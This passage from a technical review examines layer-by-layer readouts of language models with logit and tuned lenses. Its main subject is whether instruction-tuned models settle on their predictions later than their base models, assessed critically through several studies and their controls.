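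A fixed history solves this by feeding both models the same tokens. At each position, the researcher records the readouts, ignores the token the model would have chosen, and feeds in the next token of the prepared text. Zhou says all the comparisons use matched histories, but the main curves include 1.38 million positions from base Mistral 7B and 0.50 million from the tuned version, so they can't cover the same positions. The separate fixed-history replay is the better-controlled comparison.

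The source of the text can bias the comparison between a tuned model and its base model. A tuned model's answer consists of tokens to which that model gave high probability, but which the base model might never have produced. Text written by the base model has the opposite bias. Zhou tried both, and the difference between the models was smaller on the base models' text. Human-written text would favour neither model's own output, though most of it resembles base training data more than chat.

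The chat template needs its own comparison. Zhou ran the base model on plain text and the tuned model both with and without its template. The total difference then splits into two parts:

(tuned with template − base) = (tuned with template − tuned plain) + (tuned plain − base)

The first part on the right is the effect of the template on the tuned model, and the second is the effect of the weights when both models receive plain text. With the template, only the answer tokens are identical, because the tuned model also has the template's markers in its context. Running the base model with the template would complete the design by showing whether the markers delay settling even in a model not trained to use them.

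### Averaging over layers, positions and prompts

Researchers don't all calculate relative depth in the same way. Hu counts layers from 0 and divides by one less than the number of layers, so the twentieth of 32 layers is at 19/31 ≈ 0.61. Counting from 1 and dividing by the number of layers gives 20/32 ≈ 0.63. Rounding matters more for averages over a few layers, because the last 20% of a 32-layer model is 6.4 layers, which could mean six or seven.

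The mix of tokens can also make two models' average depths differ. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that function words and punctuation tend to reach the top of the readouts earlier than nouns and verbs. Suppose two models both settle function words at layer 10 and other words at layer 20. If function words make up half of one model's text and 30% of the other's, the averages are 15 and 17. A fixed history prevents this if researchers use the same positions for both models. They also have to decide whether to include the start of the answer, where tuning concentrates the predictions most.

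Because tokens from the same answer resemble each other, Zhou estimates uncertainty by resampling whole prompts where the data permit. This bootstrap draws as many prompts as there were originally, with repeats allowed, keeps all the tokens from each, and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

One of Zhou's experiments used 600 prompts with 128 tokens each, or 76,800 positions per model. If the gaps at two positions from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average would be 1 + 127 × 0.05 = 7.35 times the variance for independent tokens. An interval that ignored this would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.7. Even resampling prompts doesn't capture the variation between model families, so a narrow interval from six model pairs shows that the result is stable for those six but gives little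 assurance about a seventh.

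## At what depth do next-token predictions form?

The plain logit lens usually shows little of the final prediction in the first half of a model and most of it in the last third. The tuned lens shows some of it from the first layer. The depth varies a lot between tokens. In a 32-layer model, the word "the" may become the top prediction after about five layers, and the first token of a long place name only after about 25.

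### Frequent tokens in the first layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, an October 2025 preprint revised in March 2026, follows predictions through four models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers used the tuned lenses that the method's inventors had published for these models. They cut off English Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded each layer's top prediction for the next token.

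They also sorted each vocabulary by how often its tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of the text, the next 90 make up 16–20%, the next 900 make up 16–21%, and tens of thousands of others make up the remaining 35–40%.

In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens rank first in more than 75% of first-layer readouts but only 33% of final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent rank first in about 10% of early readouts, and their share roughly quadruples by the last layer. By then, another token has replaced about 80% of the very frequent tokens that ranked first at layer 1, and nearly all of the rare ones. The researchers call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers have little context and so favor tokens that are frequent overall, and later layers replace the guess.

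Another possible explanation is that the early vectors hold little that an affine map can decode. The tuned lens would then default to each token's average frequency, and the most common tokens would rank first whether or not the model was guessing.

In the first of two checks on the tuned lens, the researchers averaged each token's probability over many passages. The tuned lens's averages in early layers matched the model's final averages, so it does not give frequent tokens more probability overall than the model does. The logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers, and its averages approached the model's final averages only as depth increased. This is consistent with its early readouts, in which rare tokens rank highest.

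For the second check, they retrained the tuned lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, giving it about the same weight as a token of medium frequency. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers. They add that the lens has the same training objective at every layer, so a bias from the objective should also appear in late layers, and it doesn't.

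The checks make it unlikely that the lens inflates frequent tokens, but they don't show that the early guesses come from the model rather than the lens. A decoder with no information about the text would also match the average token frequencies, and the tuned lens's early advantage over the logit lens comes mostly from its constant offset. Late-layer vectors contain much more information about the text, so the lens would rely less on frequencies there. A more direct test would be to give the lens layer-1 vectors from unrelated passages. If "the" were the top prediction just as often at the same positions, the guess would not depend on the passage.

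### Function words, facts and multiple choice

The same researchers grouped predicted tokens by part of speech, with 100,000 prefixes per category for each model. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first became the readout's top token at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the readout's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

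The frequency effect accounts for some of this difference. Counting the last time a token reaches the top, instead of the first, doesn't remove the problem. If "the" ranks first by default and is also the final prediction, it can stay on top throughout, and the model will appear to have settled on it very early.

Factual prompts are a better test because their answers are mostly uncommon words. The researchers tracked each token of the answer to prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", using only answers the model got right.

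| Token of the answer | Average layer at which it first ranks first |
|---|---|
| Only token, Pythia 6.9B | 15 |
| Only token, Llama 3 8B | 20 |
| First of several, both models | 25 |
| First of three, Pythia 6.9B | 27 |
| Second of three, Pythia 6.9B | 20 |
| Third of three, Pythia 6.9B | 12 |

As expected, later tokens need fewer layers, since "City" is easy to guess after "New York". The difference between one-token answers and the first token of longer ones is harder to explain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* suggests that the model has to anticipate the rest of a long answer before it can begin. But tokenizers tend to give single tokens to common words, so the one-token answers are probably also better-known names, and those facts may be easier for the models.

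When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than one-token answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 marked where each wrong answer ended. The later tokens in an answer still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first, so the order within an answer is a more reliable result than the extra depth for long answers.

On questions with a fixed set of answers, by contrast, the permitted answers moved into the top ranks within about the first half of the network, and the remaining layers changed their order. The researchers gave the models four worked examples and then a new question from one of four tests, including MMLU (a broad set of exam questions with options A to D) and a sentiment test (whether a text is positive or negative). In Pythia 6.9B, the leading MMLU option kept changing, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On the sentiment test, "positive"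 led on average until the last layer.

To check this without a lens, the researchers copied the vector at the last position from a sentiment question into an MMLU question at the same layer. Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. So by that later layer, the vector determines which kind of answer the model gives. It might contain the ranked options themselves, or it might only identify the task, with later layers retrieving the options.

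In three of the four models, this switch happened close to the layer estimated with the tuned lens. The estimate was the first layer at which the permitted answers filled all the top places. In Llama 3 8B the estimate was too late, because "neutral", which was not an option, or a lower-case version of an answer often took one of those places.

### Layer by layer in the smallest GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) mainly studies the last MLP block of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, but it also reports the accuracy of both lenses after every layer, measured on 204,800 tokens of encyclopedic text. A readout counts as correct if its top token is the actual next token in the text, so the figures don't measure agreement with the model's own output. The table numbers the layers from 1, but Balogh numbers them from 0.

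| After layer | Logit lens correct | Tuned lens correct | First correct here (tuned lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.9% |
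| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% |

Under the tuned lens, accuracy jumps in the first layer, rises by about one point per layer up to layer 5, and then gains more than five points in each of layers 8, 9 and 10. It reaches nearly half of its final value after layer 7, while accuracy under the logit lens does not pass half of its final value until layer 9. The choice of lens therefore moves the halfway point by one or two of this model's 12 layers.

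Balogh calls the last column "first lock-in", but a token counts even if it loses the lead in the next layer. The column adds up to about 47%, and the model's final accuracy is 39%. So at about 8% of positions, the readout was correct at some layer but the final output was wrong.

In GPT-2 Small, the layer at which the predicted token takes the lead varies from the first to the last. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" is the top prediction from the first layer. In a sentence about astronauts landing in 1969, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the MLP of layer 11, and in a statement of the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only in layer 12. But GPT-2 Small is very small by current standards, and Balogh tested it on only one kind of text, so the pattern may not carry over to other models.

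### Four stages or three phases

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and found that the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Damage was worst at the first and last layers, and the middle was very tolerant. From this and several other measurements, they propose that inference has four stages:

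1. **Detokenization.** The early layers combine fragments into words and names. Attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of a word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model works out meanings that do not yet affect the readout. A linear probe is best at telling whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences when it reads the middle layers, where the logit lens still has high entropy.
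3. **Prediction ensembling.** From around the midpoint, the entropy of the logit lens readout and its KL divergence from the final distribution fall steadily. "Prediction neurons", which are MLP neurons that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, become more common and peak at about 85% of depth.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which push down particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The MLP blocks also add larger vectors.

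The steepest fall in KL divergence coincides with the rise in prediction neurons, but Lad and colleagues did not remove the neurons to test whether they cause the fall. The evidence for the fourth stage includes an intervention in which they ran a block of five layers from the second half of the model twice, which made the final distribution more concentrated. They also warn that the stage boundaries are approximate, that a single layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average.

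Two studies cited in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* are also consistent with a late stage of adjustment. Geva et al. (2022) found that the top token is often fixed before the last layer, while later layers keep changing the other candidates. Lioubashevski et al. (2024) extended this finding to the lower ranks, which become fixed one after another.

The second stage is less well supported because the evidence that features "are not yet used for prediction" comes from the logit lens. The lens can give the same high entropy when the model has formed a prediction that the lens can't decode as when it hasn't formed one yet.

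In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) tried to distinguish between these possibilities by studying the trained maps. They fitted tuned lenses to eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and wrote each layer's matrix as the identity plus a correction. For each layer, they found the directions in the residual stream that the correction acts on most strongly, then measured how similar these directions were in neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

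The similarity rises over the early layers, stays roughly level, and then falls. The last two columns show how often each lens's top token matches the model's final top token.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | From 20% to 35% | About 1% |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | Up to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | Still rising | 30–50% |

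According to Lombardo and colleagues, the first phase places several candidates in overlapping directions, the second raises one of them above the others, and the third moves it into directions that the unembedding can decode. The paper gives inconsistent figures for agreement at the first layer, about 20% in one place and 28–33% in another. Even the lower figure is too high to come from always guessing the same token, since "the" makes up only 4–5% of text. The first layer therefore already contains some information specific to the passage.

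The names of the phases imply more than the data support. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and the large gap between the lenses in the first two phases could also arise if the trained maps perform some of the later layers' computation. The number of phases also depends partly on the method, which looks for exactly one break in each half of the network.

Deeper models add most of their extra layers to the middle phase. Among the OLMo 2 models, each additional layer adds about 0.62 layers to the middle phase, 0.26 to the first and 0.11 to the last. At that rate, going from 32 to 64 layers would add about 20 layers to the middle, eight to the beginning and four to the end. In the Qwen 2.5 models, the middle takes 0.89 of each additional layer and the last phase doesn't grow. These slopes come from only a few models per family, but they suggest that relative depth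 can be misleading when comparing models of different sizes. If the last phase has a fixed number of layers, it starts at a later percentage of total depth in a deeper model.

Both accounts describe a long middle section of layers that performs useful computation but doesn't make the final token readable to the logit lens, followed by a short final section with large MLP updates. Lombardo and colleagues place the start of their last phase at about 79% of depth on average, not far from the 85% at which Lad and colleagues see prediction neurons peak.

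The four-stage and three-phase accounts can both be true, though they seem to disagree about when convergence begins. In the four-stage account, the logit lens starts to approach the final distribution near the model's midpoint. In the three-phase account, its top token is still wrong at least 90% of the time until the last fifth of the model's depth. These findings are compatible because a distribution can move towards the final one long before its top token is right. The four-stage study also used smaller models, so a fixed number of final layers would take up a larger share of their depth.

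### Do harder problems take more layers?

If a model could adapt its use of depth, answers to easy questions would become readable at earlier layers than answers to hard ones. Curth and colleagues tested this with their family stories, in which difficulty is the number of relations to combine. They generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten relations, all with single-token answers.

In all the models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens gave family words very high probability starting at a layer around two thirds of the way up. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on short chains began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task, and the depth at which a model solves long chains can't be measured if it doesn't solve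 them.

In the patching experiments, information about a changed relation spread from its own position to later ones at an earlier layer when the chain was longer. In stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, it also reached the last position at an earlier layer, perhaps leaving more layers to work on the answer. It did not reach the last position earlier in stories with more varied relations.

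Two studies from 2025 did not find this effect. Csordás, Manning and Potts found no evidence that models use later layers to combine intermediate results in multi-step questions. Yi Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no systematic change in the relative depth models use as tasks get harder, on tests ranging from everyday language understanding to competition mathematics. Curth and colleagues suspect that these studies missed the effect because they averaged over every token of long answers. This is plausible, since a difficult proof contains many easy words. However, their own positive result comes from one artificial task and appears in only some of the models.

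They found a clearer effect after training GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of the stories. In models whose weights were all trained, especially the larger ones, family words became readable much earlier, and accuracy rose later on harder stories than on easier ones. Other models were trained with LoRA, which here added small trainable parts only to the attention blocks. Their answers became readable at about the same depth as before, whatever the length of the chain.

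Training can therefore shift the depth at which an answer becomes readable without changing the architecture. This case was extreme, however, because the fully trained models had learned from the answer token alone, 20 times over, and lost their general ability to model language. They also did worse on chains longer than those they were trained on, which the LoRA models could handle.

### Correct answers that later layers overwrite

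*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examines prompts that contain misleading examples. As Curth and colleagues summarise it, the accuracy of the logit lens readout peaked at intermediate layers and then declined. The decline may occur because the later layers take the examples into account. If a prompt labels every cheerful review "negative", a model that copies the pattern is doing what the prompt seems to require, so the decline doesn't necessarily show that the model abandoned a correct answer by mistake.

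Later work has found similar reversals without misleading examples. The sharpest was the fall in Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on ten-relation stories, though the missing chat template may explain much of it. In almost all the models that Curth and colleagues tested, the probability of family words dipped in the last layers and the entropy rose again. They suggest that the final layers may be improving calibration, the match between the model's confidence and how often it is right. They also cite a 2024 study of factual recall by Lv and others, which found an "anti-overconfidence" effect in the final layer.

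This doesn't fit well with residual sharpening, in which entropy falls towards the end. The difference may come from the texts. Lad and colleagues averaged over general text, where most readouts start out flat, while the family stories have only a few plausible answers and the readout is already concentrated by two thirds of the depth. Normalisation may also have made those intermediate readouts look too concentrated. If so, some of the later rise in entropy only corrects an artefact of the lens.

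Balogh found that, among 77,950 tokens in fairly predictable contexts, the last MLP block in GPT-2 Small moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points, even though the average probability of the correct token fell by 0.02. A layer can therefore improve overall accuracy while overwriting many correct predictions. Some correct predictions that disappear between earlier layers were probably just lucky guesses at frequent words.

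## Do instruction-tuned models settle later than their base models?

Instruction-tuned models settled later than their base models in the most direct test so far. Zhou compared six such pairs, and in every pair the tuned model's readouts stayed further from its own final distribution in the later layers than the base model's did from its own. The size of this difference depends on the chat template and on which model wrote the text. The difference is close to zero when both models read the base model's text and the comparison covers only positions with similar final confidence.

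### Six pairs and their curves

The pairs come from Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and DeepSeek. Five are dense models, which send every token through all of each MLP block. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the largest at about 16 billion parameters, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many smaller MLPs.

| Model family | Layers | Positions, base model | Positions, tuned model |
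|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 1.27 million | 0.81 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.52 million | 0.50 million |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | 0.48 million | 0.64 million |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 1.38 million | 0.50 million |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 0.37 million | 0.17 million |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 0.18 million | 0.16 million |

For the main curves, Zhou decoded every layer with a tuned lens and averaged the convergence gap over all positions. The instruction-tuned models received prompts in their chat templates, and the base models received plain text. Every curve has to reach zero at the last layer, so the relevant comparison is how early each one gets close. In all six families, the instruction-tuned model's curve is higher through much of the network, including the later layers. Zhou plots the curves but doesn't tabulate the values, so it's hard to judge how large the difference is relative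 to the base model's gap.

The base models contributed 4.2 million positions and the tuned models 2.8 million. Zhou introduces a later test to remove differences in the length of freely generated text, so each model's curve probably comes from text that model generated. Base models often keep generating text after they should stop, which may be why most of them have more positions. If their text was also more repetitive, or had more easy words, their curves could be lower for that reason alone.

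The curves therefore compare models used with different prompt formats and probably different text, so they can't separate the effect of the changed weights from the effects of those differences.

### Positions with equally confident endings

Endpoint matching removes most of the difference in final confidence. With it, the instruction-tuned models' gap in the late layers was still larger than the base models' by 0.425 nats under the plain logit lens (95% confidence interval 0.356 to 0.493) and by 0.762 nats under the tuned lens (0.709 to 0.814).

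KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so exponentiating these numbers makes them easier to interpret. An extra 0.425 nats means that the tuned model's late readouts overstate the probabilities of the tokens they favour by a further factor of e^0.425 ≈ 1.5, on a geometric average. With the tuned lens, the factor is about 2.1.

Zhou doesn't define "late" for this comparison. In the experiments that replace layers, it means the last 20%.

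Endpoint matching rules out the objection that tuned models only seem to settle later because their final predictions are more confident, at least to the extent that top probability, entropy and margin measure confidence. It doesn't control for differences in text or prompt format, since two matched positions can come from quite different passages.

The agreement between the lenses also makes the result less likely to be an artifact of one decoder. The larger tuned-lens figure needs some caution, because a lens that fits the base model better would exaggerate the delay, and Zhou doesn't state what text the lenses were trained on or whether each checkpoint had its own. The plain lens isn't trained, so 0.425 is the safer estimate.

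But the plain lens can also mislead. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied whether middle layers favour a wrong answer before later layers correct it. For Llama, the plain lens put the size of this effect at 0.72, but inserting the same vectors into a neutral prompt, to see which answer they actually produced, gave only 0.023. This kind of error would cancel out in Zhou's comparison if it affected the base and tuned models equally, but not if tuning changes how readable the intermediate vectors are.

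### Movement between layers

Zhou's two "endpoint-free" checks, which don't use the final distribution as a reference, both gave higher values for the tuned models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between adjacent layers was 0.052 higher (0.048 to 0.057). The number of later top-1 changes was 0.203 higher (0.190 to 0.215), or about one extra change for every five positions.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that the result comes only from tiny final probabilities inflating the KL divergence. The second check also shows that the leading token changes more often, so the difference isn't confined to the runners-up. Neither check rules out a single abrupt jump at the last layer, which would raise both measures, and both measures still depend on final confidence.

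The paper describes these checks in two conflicting ways, as measuring movement from layer to layer in each model and as comparing the two models at the same layer. Only the first fits the reported numbers, which are tuned-minus-base differences. Comparing the models at the same layer would give a single divergence for the pair, with no separate values to subtract.

Zhou omits some details that affect the interpretation. The paper doesn't specify the layer from which the later changes are counted, or whether the 0.052 is an average per step or a total over several steps. In the results table, Zhou describes the extra top-1 changes as the tuned model changing its top token "later", but a count alone doesn't show at which layers the changes occur. The models read identical text in these checks, and Zhou doesn't state which model wrote it, which is an important omission.

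### One answer, with and without the chat template

In the fixed-history replay, the base and tuned models predict from the same answer. For each prompt, the tuned model wrote one answer using its chat template. Zhou then ran that answer through the base model on plain text and through the tuned model both with its template and on plain text. The replay used the plain logit lens and covered only four of the six pairs, those from dense families with complete records.

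A second replay used text that the base models had written from plain prompts. The table gives the differences in the late convergence gap for both replays, in nats, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Text and comparison | Tuned with template − base | Tuned on plain text − base | Tuned with template − tuned on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's text, same positions | +1.181 (1.153 to 1.211) | +0.549 (0.531 to 0.568) | +0.632 (0.611 to 0.654) |
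| Tuned model's text, endpoint matching | +0.548 (0.502 to 0.594) | +0.202 (0.158 to 0.247) | +0.357 (0.306 to 0.411) |
| Base model's text, same positions | +0.610 (0.135 to 1.079) | +0.429 (0.155 to 0.639) | +0.181 (−0.105 to 0.467) |
| Base model's text, endpoint matching | +0.025 (−0.183 to 0.233) | +0.012 (−0.040 to 0.064) | −0.106 (−0.274 to 0.111) |

On the tuned model's text, the difference with the template was +1.181 nats. Different answer lengths can't explain this, and neither can one model having written easier text than the other. Without the template, the difference was +0.549 nats, so the template accounted for slightly more than half of the effect. The rest must come from the change in weights, since without the template both models received the same plain text.

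Endpoint matching reduced these numbers a great deal. The difference with the template fell from 1.181 to 0.548, so more than half of it went with the differences in final confidence. The difference on plain text fell from 0.549 to 0.202, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in the ratios described above. (The matched columns don't add up exactly, presumably because each comparison gives different weights to the confidence ranges.)

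The 0.202 figure is the best starting point for judging what the new weights do by themselves. It is clearly above zero, but less than half of the 0.425 from the main endpoint-matched analysis and about a sixth of 1.181. The 0.548 figure includes the template, so it is arguably better for judging how the models behave in normal use.

Running a model with and without the chat template is an established way to separate the effects of its weights from those of the format. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how chat models refer to themselves, cites earlier work in which the template changed how much a model relied on documents supplied with a question. The separation is imperfect because all the training stages after the base stage depend on the template, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction to the subject.

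The template may delay settling because its markers put the tuned model into an answering mode that uses more computation in the late layers. Or the markers may delay settling in any model, in which case adding the template should also raise the base model's gap by about 0.6 nats.

Zhou didn't test the base model with the template, and the result would have been hard to interpret. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of one of Zhou's models, generated gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. A replay doesn't require the base model to write anything sensible, but its readouts might mostly reflect difficulty processing the template's markers. The same paper suggests a cleaner design for base-versus-tuned comparisons in general, in which the base model first sees a few examples in a matching instruction format.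 The examples would give it a question-and-answer setting without relying on markers it can't use.

In the existing data, the tuned models settled earlier with plain text than with the template they were trained on, even though plain text is the unfamiliar format for them. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar input delays settling.

### When the base model writes the text

On the base models' text, the tuned models with their templates still had a larger late gap, by 0.610 nats, when compared at the same positions. This is about half the difference on the tuned models' text, and its interval runs from barely above zero to more than 1. The template's contribution was no longer distinguishable from zero. After endpoint matching, the overall difference was +0.025 nats, with an interval from −0.183 to +0.233.

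Zhou treats this replay as a stress test and claims only that its results point in the same direction as before, because its endpoints were not matched closely enough to meet the limit set in advance (a standardised mean difference of 0.155, compared with 0.061 in the replay of the tuned models' text). This is a fair reason not to treat +0.025 as a precise estimate.

Even so, the imbalance probably can't account for the whole change from 0.548 to 0.025. If the remaining difference in confidence affected the gap roughly linearly, the gap would have to change by about 3.4 nats per standard deviation to hide 0.52 nats. That would be a very strong dependence, given that the total difference before matching was only 0.61. Imbalance in several quantities at once could have a larger effect than this rough calculation suggests, and a smaller delay could easily remain hidden.

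Imprecision doesn't fully explain the difference either. The upper end of the interval on the base models' text, 0.233, is well below the lower end on the tuned models' text, 0.502. The same is true for the comparison on plain text, where the interval is narrow and the corresponding ends are 0.064 and 0.158 nats. If the intervals are reliable, the matched delay is smaller on the base models' text.

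Their reliability is harder to judge because the two replays differ in precision. For the same-position comparison with the template, the interval is 16 times as wide on the base models' text as on the tuned models' text. If the number of independent prompts were the only difference, the replay on the tuned models' text would need about 265 times as many prompts as the other. Zhou doesn't explain the gap, but it is more likely that results varied far more between prompts on the base models' text, or that the intervals were calculated differently.

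The delay may be real but limited to text such as an assistant's reply, which tuned models are trained to produce. On such text, a tuned model's late layers may adjust wording, format and tone, which would change the prediction near the end of the network. Those layers may have little to adjust in a base model's continuation, such as a list of further quiz questions, so tuned models would settle there at about the same depth as base models.

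The choice of text could also bias the comparison. Suppose that, at equal confidence, tuned models settle later by d on average, and that any model settles later by a on its own text than on the other model's. The delay would then be d + a = 0.548 on the tuned model's text and d − a = 0.025 on the base model's text. Solving gives d ≈ 0.29 and a ≈ 0.26, so nearly half of the matched delay on the tuned model's text would come from the choice of text. There is no particular reason to think that models settle later on their own text, and the effect needn't be the same size for both models. The calculation only illustrates how much the result could depend on the choice of text.

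Repetition may also affect the comparison. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Hu's experiment. Two models that are both copying the last phrase may well settle at similar depths. Zhou doesn't describe how repetitive the base models' continuations were.

Human-written text could help tell these possibilities apart, particularly if the test included both helpful replies and ordinary articles. A delay on the replies but not on the articles would suggest that it depends on answering. A similar, moderate delay on both would fit better with a general change in the model, with the measurement partly distorted by the choice of text in the replays. Until somebody runs this test, the claim that instruction-tuned models settle later should be limited to text like their own answers.

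Zhou gives the weak result less prominence than the strong ones. The conclusion lists the fixed-history replay among the controls that the gap survives "across six" pairs, but the replay covered only four families. The limitations section mentions that the replay on the base models' text has the same sign, a weaker template effect and imperfect balance, but it omits the near-zero matched difference, which appears only in an appendix table. The matched template effect in that table is negative, so the claim of a consistent sign holds only for the same-position comparison.

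### One preprint and no replication

The study is a preprint by a single author at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in May 2026. As of October 2026, there seems to be no revised version or independent replication. Anyone can regenerate the quoted numbers on an ordinary processor using the code and summary files Zhou released, but this wouldn't reveal errors in how the text was generated or the lenses were trained. Repeating the replacement experiments from the original models takes several GPUs.

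The closest agreement comes from *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026), which examines whether models can save computation by stopping at an intermediate layer. Among variants of Qwen3-4B, the post-trained ones generally showed "delayed logit alignment" compared with the base model. This supports the finding with a different measure, but Qwen3-4B is already one of the six families, so the result provides little evidence about whether the pattern extends to others. *The Alignment Paradox*, by contrast, reports that base and tuned models both commit to their top token at 85% of depth or later, though models can differ in convergence gap without differing in commitment depth.

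A companion paper, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026), instead measures how much a tuned model's late layers depend on that model's own earlier layers to have their effect. The dependence was almost the same on text written by the tuned model (+1.51 logits) as on text written by the base model (+1.49 logits). This is reassuring about the general method of comparing paired models. It doesn't resolve the weak result on settling, because the companion paper looks at positions where the two models prefer different tokens, while the convergence gap averages over all kinds of positions.

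All six pairs are open models with about 4 to 16 billion parameters, smaller than the leading commercial systems. Extra layers don't spread evenly over the phases of prediction, so a delay measured in the last fifth of a 32-layer network may look quite different in one twice as deep.

The study also treats all the training between the base model and the released assistant as one step. Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning could each affect settling differently, or even in opposite directions that partly cancel out. Researchers could investigate this in OLMo 2 7B without training anything, because the checkpoints after each stage are public. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used them to study how well models keep track of information given in the prompt. Recall failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after supervised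 fine-tuning, then only to 49 and 48 after the later stages. Measuring Zhou's convergence gap at the same four points could show whether most of the delay also arrives with supervised fine-tuning.

Such a comparison would still need a control for further training of any kind. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* found that stopping early also became less reliable as base training progressed, and attributes this to models concentrating important decisions in the final layers. Some of the later settling may therefore come from extra training in general rather than from instruction tuning specifically. The natural control would be to train a base model further on ordinary documents, using about as much data and changing the weights by about as much as instruction tuning does, and then measure its convergence gap on the same text.

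## Do other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models agree?

Until someone replicates Zhou's measurements, the closest evidence comes from studies that compared base and tuned models for other reasons. Two preprints from the second half of 2026 are the most relevant because they follow predictions layer by layer. One describes the timing as comparable in base and tuned models, and the other finds that the direction of the change depends on the model family.

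### Confident answers to trivia questions

*The Alignment Paradox*, from September 2026, is mainly about overconfidence. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked 22,267 trivia questions of five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted the wrong answers whose tokens had a mean probability of at least 0.95. The tuned models produced 10 to 35 times as many of these as their base models.

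To find where in the network this confidence arises, the researchers applied the plain logit lens to Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. They recorded the commitment depth of the first token in confident answers, both wrong and correct. Each group had 500 answers, except for the base models' confident errors, which numbered only 97 and 50. The table gives the average layer, with relative depth in brackets.

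| Model and answers | Base | Tuned | Difference in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers), wrong | 27.94 (0.873) | 28.36 (0.886) | +0.42 |
| Mistral-7B, correct | 27.19 (0.850) | 27.26 (0.852) | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers), wrong | 32.12 (0.892) | 35.34 (0.982) | +3.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct | 31.59 (0.878) | 35.35 (0.982) | +3.76 |

The researchers call the timing comparable because both kinds of model commit at 85% of depth or later. That is fair for Mistral-7B but not for Qwen3-8B, where the base model commits about four layers before the end and the tuned model commits less than one layer before it. The tuned model commits later in all four comparisons. The table has no error bars and covers only two pairs of models, so the Mistral differences could easily be zero, but none of the results contradict Zhou.

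Taking only confident answers is a crude form of endpoint matching, since every answer ends at a similar level of confidence. The match is imperfect, because the first token of a confident error has an average final probability of 0.961 in the tuned Qwen3-8B and 0.922 in the base model. Lower confidence tends to make commitment look later, so this imbalance should have made the base model look late and can't explain why the tuned model commits later.

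The choice of questions is a bigger worry. The base models are confidently wrong so rarely that these few errors may come from unusual questions, such as those with a popular wrong answer. The paper's formulas also differ. The formula in the main text applies the final normalisation before unembedding, but the one in the appendix that reports these depths omits it, which can change which token ranks first.

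### Lower entropy in the middle, larger margins at the end

The researchers put more weight on entropy than on timing. At layer 16, the tuned models' readouts had lower entropy than the base models', with an effect size of 2.72 (the difference between the averages, in standard deviations). If both sets of entropies followed bell curves of equal width, over 99% of the tuned readouts would have lower entropy than the base average.

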